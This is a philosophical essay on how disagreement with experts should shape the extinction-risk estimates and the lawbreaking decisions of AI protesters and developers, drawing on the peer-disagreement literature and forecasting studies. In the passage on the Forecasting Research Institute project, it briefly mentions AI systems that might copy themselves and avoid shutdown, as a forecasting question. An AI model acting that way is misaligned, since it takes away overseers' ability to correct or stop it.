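In *Quam dilecta*, van Inwagen (1994) asks how he can go on believing that free will is incompatible with determinism when David Lewis, "a philosopher of truly formidable intelligence and insight and ability", understood every argument he could offer and rejected the conclusion. Van Inwagen later suggested that in such a case you may have an insight you can't put into words. If your opponent lacks it, the disagreement needn't show that you have made a mistake.

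People can know things they can't explain. Rosa may have developed a feel for how optimisation goes wrong, much as a doctor can see that a patient is ill before knowing what is wrong. But a researcher who has spent twenty years getting neural networks to work may have a feel for how brittle they are, which is just as hard to convey. The philosopher Richard Feldman objects to appeals to private evidence with an example. You and I look out at the same lawn, and I seem to see the dean standing there while you seem to see nobody. Neither of us can share our experience with the other, yet both of us should become less sure. Rosa would need some reason, other than its being hers, to think that her private evidence was better than the researcher's. The appeal to insight doesn't separate her from Tom either, since he may feel that he has seen something other people are too complacent to see.

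Enoch (2010), in *Not Just a Truthometer*, argues that we can't and shouldn't treat ourselves as "truthometers", devices with a certain chance of getting the right answer. This is an objection to the reasoning that makes equal weight attractive, which treats two people who disagree like two equally reliable thermometers reading 68 and 72 degrees, where you shouldn't favour the one in your own hand. Enoch points out that you have to use your own judgment even to assess how reliable your friend is. When the two of you disagree, you believe your friend has got something wrong, and Enoch thinks you may count that against your friend.

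Enoch is surely right that nobody can step outside their own judgment, but it is doubtful that this justifies trusting it more than a peer's. What looks like your friend's mistake may be your own. Rosa can see this from her own point of view, because she believes that the researcher is competent as firmly as she believes the arguments. If self-trust could break a tie between peers, it is hard to see why it shouldn't also count when a beginner disagrees with an expert, yet nearly everyone thinks the beginner should move. Tom and the developer also have first-person points of view, so they could appeal to self-trust too. Enoch himself thinks there is very little to say in general about peer disagreement.

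### Lackey on justified confidence

*A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance* (Lackey, 2008) argues that how far you should revise your view in a disagreement depends on how confident you were justified in being beforehand and on what you know about your own situation. In Lackey's best-known example, she and a colleague, Harry, are counting who will attend a conference. Two people are going on Wednesday and two on Thursday, so she says four, but Harry says that two and two don't make four. She needn't become any less sure of her arithmetic, because something has gone badly wrong with one of them, and she knows that she isn't drunk, joking or ill but can't be as certain about Harry.

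Lackey thus lets Harry's answer count against his reliability, which the rule of Independence forbids. Her view distinguishes Rosa from Tom because it requires *justified* confidence, and Tom has little justification for his. But it doesn't let Rosa keep her estimate. Rosa herself sees a one in ten chance that AI won't kill everyone, which is far more doubt than anyone has about whether two and two make four. And a researcher who puts the risk at 5% doesn't sound like someone who has lost the ability to think.

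Philosophers also dispute the view in cases of very high confidence. Christensen's case of the friend with the lottery ticket seems to show that you can be almost certain and still have to take a peer seriously. Besong, in *Disagreeing with Confidence*, objects that you always know more about yourself than about anyone else. If that entitles you to favor your own side whenever your confidence is high and justified, you are allowed to be dogmatic in disputes where dogmatism is plainly wrong.

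The size of the danger doesn't justify Rosa in keeping her high estimate either. Fritz and McPherson, in *Moral Steadfastness and Metaethics*, imagine that you and your friends must calculate 18% of 45 to get the code that will disarm a bomb. You get 8.10 and many of your friends get 8.20. The fact that thousands of lives depend on the answer gives you no reason to insist on yours.

Fritz and McPherson contrast this with purely moral disputes, such as whether homosexuality is permissible, where it seems reasonable to stand firm against enormous numbers of people. They grant this contrast only for the sake of argument, and it doesn't cover moral disagreements that come from factual ones. If we disagree about imprisoning Scarlet only because we disagree about whether she committed the murder, becoming less sure of her guilt should make us less sure that she belongs in prison. Likewise, a protester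 may stand firm on the principle that no company may gamble with everyone's life, but whether a particular company is doing so, and at what odds, is a question of fact.

### Whether Rosa and Tom could tell which one they are

Kelly's two views and Lackey's view distinguish Rosa from Tom, while the appeals to insight and self-trust don't. But every protester will think she is in Rosa's position. In his earlier work, Kelly said only that "life is difficult" about how hard it is to know who has weighed the evidence properly. He concedes that bad reasoning can feel exactly like good reasoning, including the sense of certainty, but he doesn't think this makes them equally good. Similarly, a drunk man's decisions aren't all equally foolish just because he can't tell which ones are foolish.

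Tom can find out more than this suggests, because it is often easier to discover where an estimate came from than whether it is right. He can recall what he thought before he joined the group, and ask whether he would now be saying 30% if everyone there said 30%. He can also try to explain, without notes, why an AI system would want to go on existing, and then give the best reply to it. If he can't, he has learned that he isn't in Rosa's position.

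In that case, he has also learned that he was deferring all along. Kelly points out that adopting your teacher's belief needn't make you less reliable, since the teacher may judge the arguments better than you do, but that your belief adds no evidence beyond the teacher's. So Tom's 90% is only as good as the judgment of whoever in his group worked it out, and he needs a reason to defer to that person over several thousand researchers. Since he already defers, accepting Premise 3 would only mean deferring to more people.

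Rosa would pass these tests, but so would somebody who had worked just as hard and misjudged one important step. Passing them therefore wouldn't show that the arguments support 90%. Rosa knows that she has done the work but not that she has got it right, so she can't rely on the supposition that made her case look so strong.

### Jackson on changing credences but not beliefs

As a compromise, Jackson proposes that when a peer disagrees, you should change your credence but not your belief. She holds that these are separate states of mind and that neither reduces to the other. To believe something is to take it as true, while a credence is a measure of how strongly the evidence supports it. We need both because they suit different tasks. When you buy car insurance, for instance, you need some idea of how likely you are to crash next year, so having no opinion about whether you will isn't enough.

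This is meant to let people respect their critics without giving up their deepest commitments. It also lets conciliationists keep believing their own theory while admitting that disagreement from good philosophers has lowered their credence in it.

What a protester may believe depends partly on how belief relates to credence. On one account, you may believe something only if your credence in it is above some threshold, such as 0.7. Soon after Rosa began to average, she would then have to stop believing that AI will kill everyone, because a credence of 0.1 is too low for that belief. Jackson thinks that the threshold may be around 0.5 or even lower, or that there may be none. If there is none, Rosa could go on believing in the catastrophe with a credence of 0.1. But if she told a crowd that AI will kill them all, without adding that she put the chance at one in ten, she would give them a false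 idea of how likely she thought it was.

Jackson suggests limiting the proposal, if necessary, to beliefs at the centre of a person's life, and letting people give way entirely about restaurant bills. Somebody who has been to jail over AI has organised part of her life around it. But the proposal best suits her belief that building superintelligence now is wrong and should stop, rather than her estimate of the risk. She may hold that belief as sincerely if she puts the risk of extinction at 10% as if she puts it at 90%, but she isn't entitled to say that extinction is nearly certain.

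The developer, by contrast, can coherently go on believing that AI won't kill everyone, because moving from 0.1% to 10% still leaves him 90% confident, which is above any plausible threshold for belief. But the car insurance example shows why that shouldn't reassure anyone. Most drivers rightly believe that they won't crash next year, and they still buy insurance.

### Yudkowsky, Lewis and modesty

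People who worry about AI have had much the same argument among themselves. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, published *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book that attacks what he calls modest epistemology, roughly the habit of assuming that you can't know better than the experts. His main example is the Bank of Japan. He had come to think from reading economists' blogs that the bank was creating too little money. The bank later changed course, and he took the economy's improvement as support for his view.

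Yudkowsky thinks people should sometimes trust their own judgment over that of experts, depending on what happens to the experts if they are wrong. You can't expect to judge a share's value better than the market does, because anyone who knew the price was wrong could make money by trading, and the trading would correct it. But a central banker who is wrong loses little, so the mistake can last for years.

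Gregory Lewis, a doctor, took the other side that autumn in an essay called *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*. He argued that on most questions you should give almost no weight to what you personally find convincing, and should adopt whatever an idealised consensus of experts would hold. He thought you could still form your own opinion and argue for it, as long as you didn't confuse it with what you believe all things considered.

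Yudkowsky's argument is less steadfast than it sounds. You can examine experts' incentives without relying on any opinion about extinction, so his test respects Independence. It instead challenges premise 2, the claim that the experts are at least as likely to be right. The test should also apply to everyone. An AI researcher who underestimates the risk of extinction will never be held accountable for the mistake, because if AI kills everybody, no one will be left to check. The same is true of superforecasters, whose accuracy is normally scored. And a protester who overestimates the risk may be admired for it. Nobody has much incentive to get this question right, which is a reason for everyone to be less confident and gives no particular support to an estimate of 90%.

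Lewis has the stronger case about Tom, because someone who hasn't weighed the arguments has no assessment of his own to compare with the consensus. But he claims too much about Rosa, because the consensus would have no basis if nobody gave the arguments any weight. Lewis can reply that Rosa should weigh the arguments and report what she finds, but still believe the consensus. On Kelly's total evidence view, though, what she finds should still have some effect on what she believes.

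Later contributions have mostly clarified the dispute. In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people were using "outside view" for several different things, including deference to experts and comparison with similar past events, and urged them to name the one they meant. The same year Michael Aird, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, recommended stating your "independent impression", which is what you would think if you ignored other people's disagreement, separately from what you believe after taking it into account. A protester could easily say, "The arguments alone would put me at 90%, and allowing for everyone who disagrees I say 15%." Giving both numbers is more informative than giving either alone, and it keeps anyone who relies on the estimate from counting the experts' views twice.

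### What happened when sceptics and worried experts argued for eight weeks

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute made an unusually thorough attempt to resolve this disagreement. Eleven experts who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, looked together for questions that might change their minds. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and in video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

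The worried group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Each median moved toward the other by about a fifth of its starting value, so nearly all of the gap remained. If both groups had adopted the average of the two starting medians, they would have finished at about 12.5%.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that an AI system could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

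They disagreed more about the longer run: how soon AI would far outdo people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group reasoned from what had happened to other animals after a more intelligent species arrived. When the organisers asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or well-being, the groups' medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

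The fact that such careful people didn't converge doesn't show that careful people needn't, because, as Kelly rightly points out, how people respond to disagreement is a separate question from how they should. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people can't go on disagreeing if they start from the same probabilities, update them correctly, and have common knowledge of one another's opinions. As Kelly notes, the result doesn't apply to people who would read the same evidence differently, and these two groups plainly read it differently.

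So their failure to converge is compatible with every view of disagreement. A conciliationist can say that both groups were stubborn, or that neither really regarded the other as peers. Kelly can say that at most one of them judged the evidence correctly, though he can't say which. Someone who rejects the uniqueness thesis can say that both were reasonable.

People who stand firm can at least do so without contempt. In *How Rational Level-Splitting Beliefs Can Help You Respond to Moral Disagreement*, Turnbull and Sampson describe a vegan who still believes that eating animals is wrong, but recognises that this wouldn't follow from the considerations her meat-eating friend thinks relevant. Someone in the worried group could likewise say, "I still think the risk is high, but I wouldn't if I trusted theoretical arguments as little as you do."

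The project's sceptics spent a median of 80 hours engaging with the arguments and still put the risk at about one in a thousand. Rosa therefore can't dismiss their low estimates by saying they never properly considered the arguments, though that is probably true of many other researchers. The worried experts heard the sceptics' best replies and remained worried, which should trouble a developer whose estimate is 0.1% just as much. But their median was 20%, so a protester at 90% would have been far above them too.

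## Whether action may follow one's own judgment

Suppose Rosa has spent three years studying the arguments for expecting AI to kill everyone, and accepts that disagreement should lower her estimate of the risk from 90% to about 10%. She still arrives at 90% each time she works through the arguments, and she can't find the mistake that so many capable people think she has made. She has two estimates, one from her own reasoning and one that also takes account of everybody else's. On the morning of a blockade she has to choose which to act on, and Premise 4 requires her to use the lower one.

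### The case for premise 4

In standard decision theory, you weigh each possible result of an act by how likely it is, add up the weighted values, and pick the act with the highest total. Say you keep a shop by a river, with $10,000 of stock on the ground floor, and moving the stock upstairs would cost you $3,000. Looking at the sky, you would put the chance of a flood at 90%. The forecasters put it at 10%, and you accept that they are better judges than you. At 90%, leaving the stock where it is has an expected cost of $9,000, so you should move it. At 10% the expected cost is $1,000, so you shouldn't. If you move it anyway because the sky *looks* like a 90% sky, you are paying to avoid a risk that you don't, on reflection, think you face. (With $50,000 of stock you should move it at either figure, so deferring about a probability doesn't always change what you should do.)

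Premise 4 also covers people who ought to change their credence and don't. A man who ignores his mechanic and convinces himself that his brakes are sound is acting consistently when he drives off, but we still blame him if he hits somebody. If the premise exempted such people, stubborn people could permissibly do more than reasonable ones, and a developer who never listened to anybody about extinction could build whatever he liked. Lowering her credence while keeping her belief, as Jackson suggests, doesn't help Rosa either, because the calculation uses only the credence.

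Acting differs from believing because a person can neither believe nor deny a claim, but must either do something or not do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Laksha, a doctor who must choose between surgery and continued medication for a patient, and whose colleagues all agree that it is a close call. Laksha should suspend judgment about which treatment is better, but she can't put off the choice of treatment in the same way, because the patient goes without surgery while she deliberates.

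Staying at home is also a choice with consequences, so a critic can't argue that Rosa should do it until somebody knows how dangerous AI is. Going to work at an AI company is a choice too, however open-minded the employee. But none of this gives Rosa a reason to use 90%. Laksha can't avoid choosing, and she should still choose by her best estimate of what will help the patient.

### Deferring about probabilities but not about values

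The philosopher of law Joseph Raz distinguished theoretical authorities, whose word gives you a reason to believe something, from practical authorities, whose instructions give you a reason to do something. A meteorologist who forecasts a gale gives a skipper a reason to expect one, while a harbour master who closes the harbour gives the skipper a reason to stay in port, whatever the skipper thinks of the forecast. AI researchers are at most theoretical authorities on extinction risk.

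Rosa can therefore take her probability partly from researchers and still decide for herself whether a 10% chance of killing everybody is tolerable. The 87% of researchers who told O'Donovan and colleagues that AI's benefits at least match its risks were combining a forecast with a judgment about how to weigh benefits, such as faster medical progress, against a chance that everyone dies. Skill with neural networks doesn't help with that judgment, though it may help with the forecast.

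Raz's distinction also creates a problem for protesters. The police who told Stop AI's members to move to the sidewalk were claiming practical authority. Raz thought such a claim succeeds when people would act better on the reasons they already have by following the instruction than by deciding for themselves. He made an exception for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly, such as choosing whom to marry. Locking someone else's door hardly qualifies. Protesters can't answer the police by saying that researchers have no authority over them, though they may have another answer, since Raz denied that there is a general duty to obey the law.

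Alison Hills argues that you often shouldn't defer to others on moral questions, even if they are reliable. In her example, Eleanor enjoys eating meat, hears from a trustworthy friend that it is wrong, and believes it without thinking it through. Her belief may be true, but she can't explain why eating meat is wrong or judge a slightly different case, so she lacks the understanding that Hills thinks acting well requires.

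This is persuasive about Eleanor, but it doesn't let Rosa ignore people who disagree with her about morality. Cosker-Rowland replies that the argument shows at most that you shouldn't *adopt* a moral view on somebody's word. It leaves open whether you should become less sure of the view you have, and becoming less sure may be how you come to understand the question better. Others object that deferring about morality would violate our autonomy. Cosker-Rowland answers that letting other people's views guide you to some extent is very different from blind obedience.

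Moral experts are also hard to identify. We can check a weather forecaster's past predictions, but we have no comparable record of who has been good at telling right from wrong. So neither Rosa nor the researchers have a special reason to defer to the other about values. She may act on her own view that nobody should gamble with everyone's life, though she should hold it with some humility. But she should still put the risk of extinction at about 10%, because the argument about values gives her no reason to go back to 90%.

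### If only one side moderates

Rosa has a better reason to keep using her own number, and it comes from politics. The philosopher Alex Worsnip imagines two groups of voters, the Twisters, who become less confident when sensible people disagree with them, and the Stickers, who never do. Suppose each group has 50 members, and on a scale of AI regulation from 0 to 10, the Twisters want 10 and the Stickers want 0. The average is 5. If the Twisters move halfway, to 5, and the Stickers stay where they are, the average falls to 2.5. Everybody still has one vote, but the average is now closer to what the Stickers want because they were unreasonable, and Worsnip thinks this is unfair.

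Worsnip proposes that in such a case the Twisters should *believe* what all their evidence supports, including the evidence that other people disagree. But they may *vote* on their "personal take", which is their view of the issue leaving the disagreement aside. He argues that this needn't be insincere. If Rosa lowers her estimate to 10% while people who run AI companies stay near zero, she could on this view still vote as someone who puts the risk at 90%.

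It is unclear how often this proposal applies to AI, because it depends on one side moderating its view and the other refusing to. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, the worried experts and the sceptics both hardly changed their estimates, so neither group was in the Twisters' position. The proposal also does little for Tom, the protester who picked up his 90% from his friends, because he has almost no view of AI to vote on once he sets other people's opinions aside.

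Hrishikesh Joshi grants that a personal take can deal with Worsnip's case, but thinks it fails when the two sides gather evidence differently. Suppose each group at first reads only its own newspapers and favours an extreme policy. The Twisters then wonder what they are missing, read the other side's case, and come to favour something moderate, while the Stickers read nothing new. Policy again drifts towards the Stickers, but this time the Twisters can't counter the drift by acting on their personal take, because their own assessment of the evidence has changed.

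Joshi finds no satisfactory solution. The Twisters could refuse to read the other side, but then they would be as irrational as the Stickers. They could go on voting by what they had read at the start, so that someone who noticed the problem in 2000 would still be voting on the evidence of 2000. Or they could vote strategically to offset the Stickers' obstinacy. To do that fairly, they would need to know what the Stickers had read on each issue, and surveys show that partisans misjudge even which policies the other side wants.

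It follows that 90% is Rosa's personal take only as long as she would still reach it today. If she reads the sceptics' best work and her own assessment drops to 50%, she can't return to 90% on the ground that nobody at OpenAI has read anything her side has written. Joshi also points out that unreliable people can have good evidence. A witness who refuses to hear a word in the suspect's favour may still have seen him put the murder weapon in his study, and a detective should want to know that. For the same reason, a developer who thinks the protesters are cranks should ask them why they came.

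### Votes for answers that the voter doubts

*Six Roles for Inclination* describes a five-player logic team that settles each answer by majority vote. One player, Ash, works through a problem and gets *p*. Then she sees that Violet, the team's best player, got the opposite. Ash should now think that Violet is probably right, but it may still be better for the team if Ash votes for *p*. Her vote changes the result only when the other four split two against two, and in that case two teammates have also reached *p* on their own.

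The table shows the team's chance of being right if every player except Violet is right 75% of the time and nobody's errors depend on anyone else's.

| How the team votes | If Violet is right 90% of the time | If Violet is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes for their own answer | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Only Ash copies Violet | 92.8% | 90.0% |
| Everyone copies Violet | 90.0% | 85.0% |

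If Violet is right 90% of the time, it happens to make no difference whether Ash alone copies her. Copying does harm once a second player joins in, because Violet then determines three of the five votes. If Violet is right 85% of the time, it does harm even when Ash alone copies her. The advice reverses if Violet is far better than Ash, for instance if Violet is right 99% of the time and Ash 60%. It can also reverse if their mistakes coincide, for instance if Violet goes wrong only on problems that Ash can't solve either.

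Ash's vote is consistent with premise 4, even though she votes for an answer she thinks is probably wrong, because she isn't ignoring the credence she ought to have. If Violet is right 85% of the time, *p* has a 61% chance of being correct in the one situation where Ash's vote matters, and under decision theory she should consider that situation. She would go wrong only if she took premise 4 to mean that you should always act as though the most likely answer were true.

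A lone juror who thinks the defendant innocent can't reason like Ash, because she knows that the other eleven disagree. But her vote to acquit still makes sense where a conviction must be unanimous, because that rule exists so that one person's doubt can prevent a conviction. A juror who gave way to the majority out of modesty would turn it into a rule of majority vote.

Research can gain from independence too. Fleisher, in *A Defense of Endorsement*, argues that a philosopher may defend a theory, build on it and stay committed to it while thinking it less than 50% likely to be true. One good reason for doing so is that nobody else is working on the theory, since the field learns more if somebody explores it. The lack of other work is not evidence for the theory and, if anything, is a reason to doubt it. Barnett, in *Philosophy Without Belief*, likewise recommends "insulated" reasoning, which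 means setting aside worries such as disagreement while working on a question.

Fleisher, however, explicitly limits endorsement to inquiry. For betting, engineering or advice on public policy, he says he would do best to follow his beliefs and credences, since they respond only to evidence. A blockade is more like engineering than inquiry, because it is meant to produce a result.

Similarly, people in the effective altruism movement commonly advise one another to report their independent impressions but act on their all-things-considered views. A medical example in *Six Roles for Inclination* shows why reporting independent impressions is sensible. Ash and Violet, now equally good at diagnosis, see the same patient and disagree. Ash responds by suspending judgment, while Violet keeps her original opinion. If they tell the patient only what they now believe, the patient hears one unsure doctor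 and one confident one, and sides with Violet. Violet's opinion has then counted twice, once directly and once through its effect on Ash.

For the same reason, if a politician plans to average Rosa's estimate with a researcher's, Rosa should report her independent estimate of 90% and explain what it leaves out.

The second half of the advice is harder to apply, because voting is an act. If Ash took it literally and acted on the answer she thinks is more likely, she would copy Violet and the team would do worse. The advice is right about Ash only if her vote counts as a report that will be combined with other people's judgments before anything happens.

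### Answering for what you do

Kaufmyn went to jail, and no AI researcher will serve any of her sentence. One might infer that people who must answer for an act should use their own judgment in deciding whether to do it, and that experts' 5% estimate of extinction risk is a poor excuse for having done nothing.

People who are responsible for an act are also responsible for how they formed the opinion behind it. A surgeon who overrode five colleagues because the patient was her responsibility would misunderstand this, and others may fairly ask why she thought she knew better. "I followed my own judgment" doesn't answer that question when someone had good reason to think their judgment was off by a factor of nine. The same applies to an engineer who helps build something lethal and says afterwards that he never believed the warnings.

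You have more freedom to act on your own judgment when you are refusing to take part. If an engineer reads the arguments and puts the chance of extinction at 90%, she can resign from an AI company without first settling whether her colleagues are right. She is responsible for her own work, and her employer can hire somebody else. Most of us would think it reasonable for her to leave even if she conceded that the experts were probably right and she was wrong, because it is hard to spend every day on work that, on your own reading of the arguments, will probably kill everyone you know. A protester who chains the company's door is deciding about *other* people's work, and they will want a better reason than the protester's peace of mind.

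### Reasons to defer more when acting

If Rosa acts on her 90% estimate, her mistakes may harm other people, whereas merely holding it harms nobody else. She might therefore need a better justification for acting on the estimate than for believing it.

Cosker-Rowland considers the principle that an act is impermissible if you aren't justified in believing that it's permissible. For example, Penny, a police officer at a shooting range, isn't justified in believing that there is no cleaner behind the targets. It seems wrong for her to fire, even if nobody is there. Suppose that thoughtful people disagree about whether protesters may lock a company's door, and that this disagreement leaves Rosa unjustified in believing that they may. By this principle, she mustn't lock the door.

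The principle works for Penny because she has the safe alternative of not shooting. Laksha has no safe alternative, since the patient may do badly with or without surgery. If people also disagree about whether Rosa may stand by while a company risks everyone's life, the principle forbids her both to act and to stand by, though she must do one or the other. It should therefore be restricted to cases where one option is known to be innocent, as in the principle of moral caution. The developer looks more like Penny than Rosa does, because he is the one about to do something that may kill others, in his case eight billion people.

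High stakes don't settle whether Rosa should act, either. The worse a mistake would be, the more it is worth checking your reasoning before you act. But Rosa could make a mistake in either direction, by obstructing useful work for nothing or by letting people finish something deadly. If she has a month to put her arguments to good critics, she should use it, and the developer should do the same before he trains a more powerful model.

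Deference also affects the case for compromise. The philosopher Simon May argues that becoming less sure of your position is no reason to adopt a compromise. His example is Jane, who favours a pro-choice policy on abortion and knows that the question is complicated. If its complexity should make her doubt her own policy, it should make her equally doubtful of a policy halfway between hers and her opponents', which has no better claim to be right. Kappel (2018), in *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise*, accepts this but adds that lower confidence can still matter indirectly, because considerations such as respect and inclusion may then carry more weight relative to others.

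The reason for the chain is that it might help prevent a catastrophe, and that chance shrinks to a ninth of its size when Rosa's estimate falls from 90% to 10%. The reason against it is that the people inside have a right to use their own office and nobody has persuaded them to leave. This reason is equally strong at either estimate. Rosa's loss of confidence is therefore not itself a reason to leave the door alone, but it makes the existing reason more likely to outweigh the case for the chain. That case would weaken less for a protester who starts at 20%, since averaging at most halves that estimate.

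### A vote, a public statement and a chained door

If Ash could skip the vote and hand in the team's answer herself, she should hand in Violet's answer. She knows only that she got *p* and that Violet, who is right 85% of the time, got the opposite. Given that they disagree, Violet has a 65% chance of being right. But if the team votes, Ash should vote for *p*, even though her evidence and credence are the same. This is because her vote takes effect only if two other people agree with her, whereas an answer she hands in takes effect regardless.

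This is the difference between contributing to a decision and replacing it, and it explains why the arguments for using your own judgment apply much better to some acts than to others.

**Voting** is the clearest contribution. If Rosa's city held a referendum on banning superintelligence, her vote would decide the outcome only if the other voters split evenly, in which case about half of them would agree with her. She may vote on her own assessment, for Worsnip's reason as well as Ash's. Ash's reason weakens if the other supporters of a ban all got their opinion from the same few activists, because their agreement is then weak evidence that she is right. Tom would do better to vote on what he has worked out for himself, even if that isn't much, than to copy his friends' 90% estimate. Rosa's vote may not depend on which estimate she uses, since many people would ban a technology they thought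 had a 10% chance of killing everyone.

A public statement contributes to a debate if its audience is able to weigh it. In *Defending Philosophy in the Face of Systematic Disagreement*, Goldberg holds that a philosopher can sincerely assert a view she doesn't believe, as long as she considers it defensible and everyone involved knows how philosophical debate works. Buckwalter, in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, would allow even scholars less freedom. He argues that researchers should believe certain claims they publish, and that research as a whole benefits when they do.

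Goldberg's condition clearly fails outside OpenAI's offices. Passers-by who hear through a bullhorn that AI *will* kill everyone take it as the speaker's forecast, not as a position offered for discussion in a seminar. Rosa could instead tell them that the arguments persuade her but that most researchers disagree. Similarly, a developer who tells a parliamentary committee that the danger is negligible should also mention the researchers who think otherwise.

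**A chained door** takes effect whether or not anyone agrees with the person who locked it. No other voters check Rosa's judgment, and no politician averages her 90% with other estimates. If several people can lock the door, the most alarmed of them determines whether it gets locked, which is how the unilateralist's curse arises. Because Rosa is acting alone, premise 4 applies as stated, and she should act on about 10%.

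Protesters can object that they were never trying to take the decision away from anyone. Stop AI's members chained the door of a closed office and wanted the publicity of a trial, so the chain was partly a public statement, and going to jail for a statement does show people that you mean it. But they could have made a statement from the sidewalk. If they stayed at the door to stop people from working, the blockade was an attempt to replace those people's decision with their own, and it has to be justified at a 10% risk of extinction. If they wanted to be heard, their own reading of the arguments may shape what they say, but they still have to explain why saying it required blocking someone else's door. A hunger striker such as Callender is in an easier position because Anthropic remains free to refuse.

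The people inside have a claim to a say that doesn't depend on how good they are at forecasting. In *Disagreement, Public Reason, and Epistemic Abstinence*, Edenberg (2025) separates what a person should believe about a political dispute, how she should treat the people on the other side, and how a society should manage the disagreement, and warns that an answer to one may not carry over to another. Edenberg defends John Rawls's political philosophy, in which what matters between citizens is civic peerhood, a mutual respect that people owe one another as free and equal, however good or bad their reasoning. Courts already refuse to decide some cases on the whole truth, for instance when they exclude evidence from an illegal search to protect the rights of the accused. So even if Rosa *knew* that the risk was 90%, she would owe the people inside some consideration as fellow citizens. For the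 same reason, a researcher's greater knowledge of AI doesn't take away her say in what happens to everyone.

*What does morality require when we disagree?* (2019) argues that when people disagree about what justice requires, they have a moral reason, though not always a decisive one, to settle the matter jointly through a procedure such as voting, compromise, delegation to experts or even a coin toss. A protester who locks a door is not using any of these procedures.

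Neither is training a powerful AI system because your own estimate of the danger is 0.1%. If the system can kill everyone, it can do so whether or not anyone outside the company agreed to the risk. The developer can reply that the law allows him to build it, and this counts for something, because legislators could have banned the work and haven't. But they haven't yet decided how much danger to accept, so they haven't decided in his favour, and until they do, he too is acting on his judgment alone. He should therefore act on roughly 10%, just as Rosa should.

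## How much probability lawbreaking needs

Suppose Rosa accepts that she should act on an extinction risk of about 10%. Under premise 5, her lawbreaking would then be unjustified, but that also depends on how much a blockade would lower the risk.

### The expected benefit of a blockade

The simplest estimate of what a protest is worth multiplies three quantities:

*p* × *r* × *V*

Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe if the protest doesn't happen, *r* is the fraction by which the protest lowers that chance, and *V* is what is at stake. Let *V* be 8 billion lives, and suppose that one blockade removes a billionth of the risk. At the AI researchers' median of 5%, which also covers some outcomes that people would survive, the expected benefit is

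0.05 × 0.000000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 0.4 lives

A protester at 90% gets 7.2 lives. Complete deference to the median therefore makes the benefit 18 times smaller.

Whether this changes what the protester should do depends on the costs. American regulators value preventing one death at very roughly $10 million, so 0.4 lives are worth about $4 million. Suppose the blockade costs other people $50,000 in police time, court time and lost work. It is then worthwhile at 5%, and also at the superforecasters' 0.38%, where the benefit is about $300,000. But if *r* is one in ten trillion, the benefit is at most $8,000 even for someone certain of extinction, so the blockade isn't worthwhile at any *p*. Moving from 90% to 5% changes the answer only if *r* is between about 0.7 and 12.5 in a trillion.

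Nobody can estimate *r* that precisely. Suppose a treaty banning superintelligence would halve the risk. If one blockade adds one in 500 million to the chance of such a treaty, *r* is one in a billion. An optimist might say it adds one in a million, which makes *r* 500 times larger. A pessimist might say blockades make the protesters look unhinged and the treaty less likely, which makes *r* negative. The higher the protesters' estimate of extinction risk, the more deaths they should expect from a blockade that backfires. If *r* is minus one in a billion, the blockade causes 0.4 expected deaths at an estimate of 5% and 7.2 at 90%.

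The formula also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a protest removes the same fraction of the risk however large the risk is. People who put extinction at 90% often think that companies and governments are in a race that hardly anything can stop, and one protest would do little to slow such a race. If the blockade instead lowers the *odds* of catastrophe by a billionth of their value, the probability falls by about *p* × (1 − *p*) × one billionth, which gives quite different results.

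| Chance of catastrophe | Expected lives saved if the blockade lowers the probability by a billionth | Expected lives saved if it lowers the odds by a billionth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.28 |
| 90% | 7.2 | 0.72 |

Under the second assumption, Rosa's move from 90% to 10% does not change the expected benefit of her blockade. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, so even the 18-fold effect of deferring is uncertain.

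### Who is an expert on what protests achieve

Academics who study social movements are the obvious people to ask how voters or politicians will react to a chained door, since skill in training neural networks doesn't help anyone predict that. Social Change Lab, a British research group, and Apollo Academic Surveys questioned 120 of these academics in 2023. Social Change Lab's *An expert survey on social movements and protest* reports that 69% called the strategic use of nonviolent disruption quite or very important to a movement's success, which made it the top-rated tactical factor. By contrast, 78% of the British public said in a YouGov poll that disruptive protest hinders the cause.

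In Apollo Academic Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), academics' views on whether disruption is effective depended heavily on the cause. For issues that the public knows about and supports, such as climate change, 69% thought it effective, compared with only 30% for well-known issues with little support, such as opposition to vaccines. For issues with little awareness and little support, 48% thought it at least somewhat effective and 42% at least somewhat ineffective. It isn't obvious which category fits Stop AI's demand for a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence. Many people worry about AI, but that doesn't mean they support such a ban.

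Some of the reasons to discount AI safety researchers' views also apply to these experts. People who like protests are probably more likely to make a career of studying them. Social Change Lab also started with a list of about 100 academics whose papers it rated highly or who edited leading journals. Just over half answered the survey, and it asked them to pass it on to colleagues.

Still, a critic who tells protesters to defer to AI researchers about *p* can't ignore what movement scholars think about *r*. Most of these scholars think disruption can work, but 45% agreed that disruptive climate protests cause a backfire effect, and a protester who cites the first finding must also accept the second. The scholars favoured actions against the institutions responsible for a harm, which counts for blocking an AI company's door and against blocking a road.

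### What experiments on disruptive protest have found

Most of the evidence comes from climate protests. The most discouraging study is *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preregistered French experiment that showed a representative sample of 8,001 people one of several protests: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport, or damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, people who saw the extreme actions were less supportive of the activists, less willing to join the movement, and less in favour of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These losses were larger for more extreme actions. The experiment found no sign of a **radical flank effect**, in which an extreme group makes a moderate one more popular.

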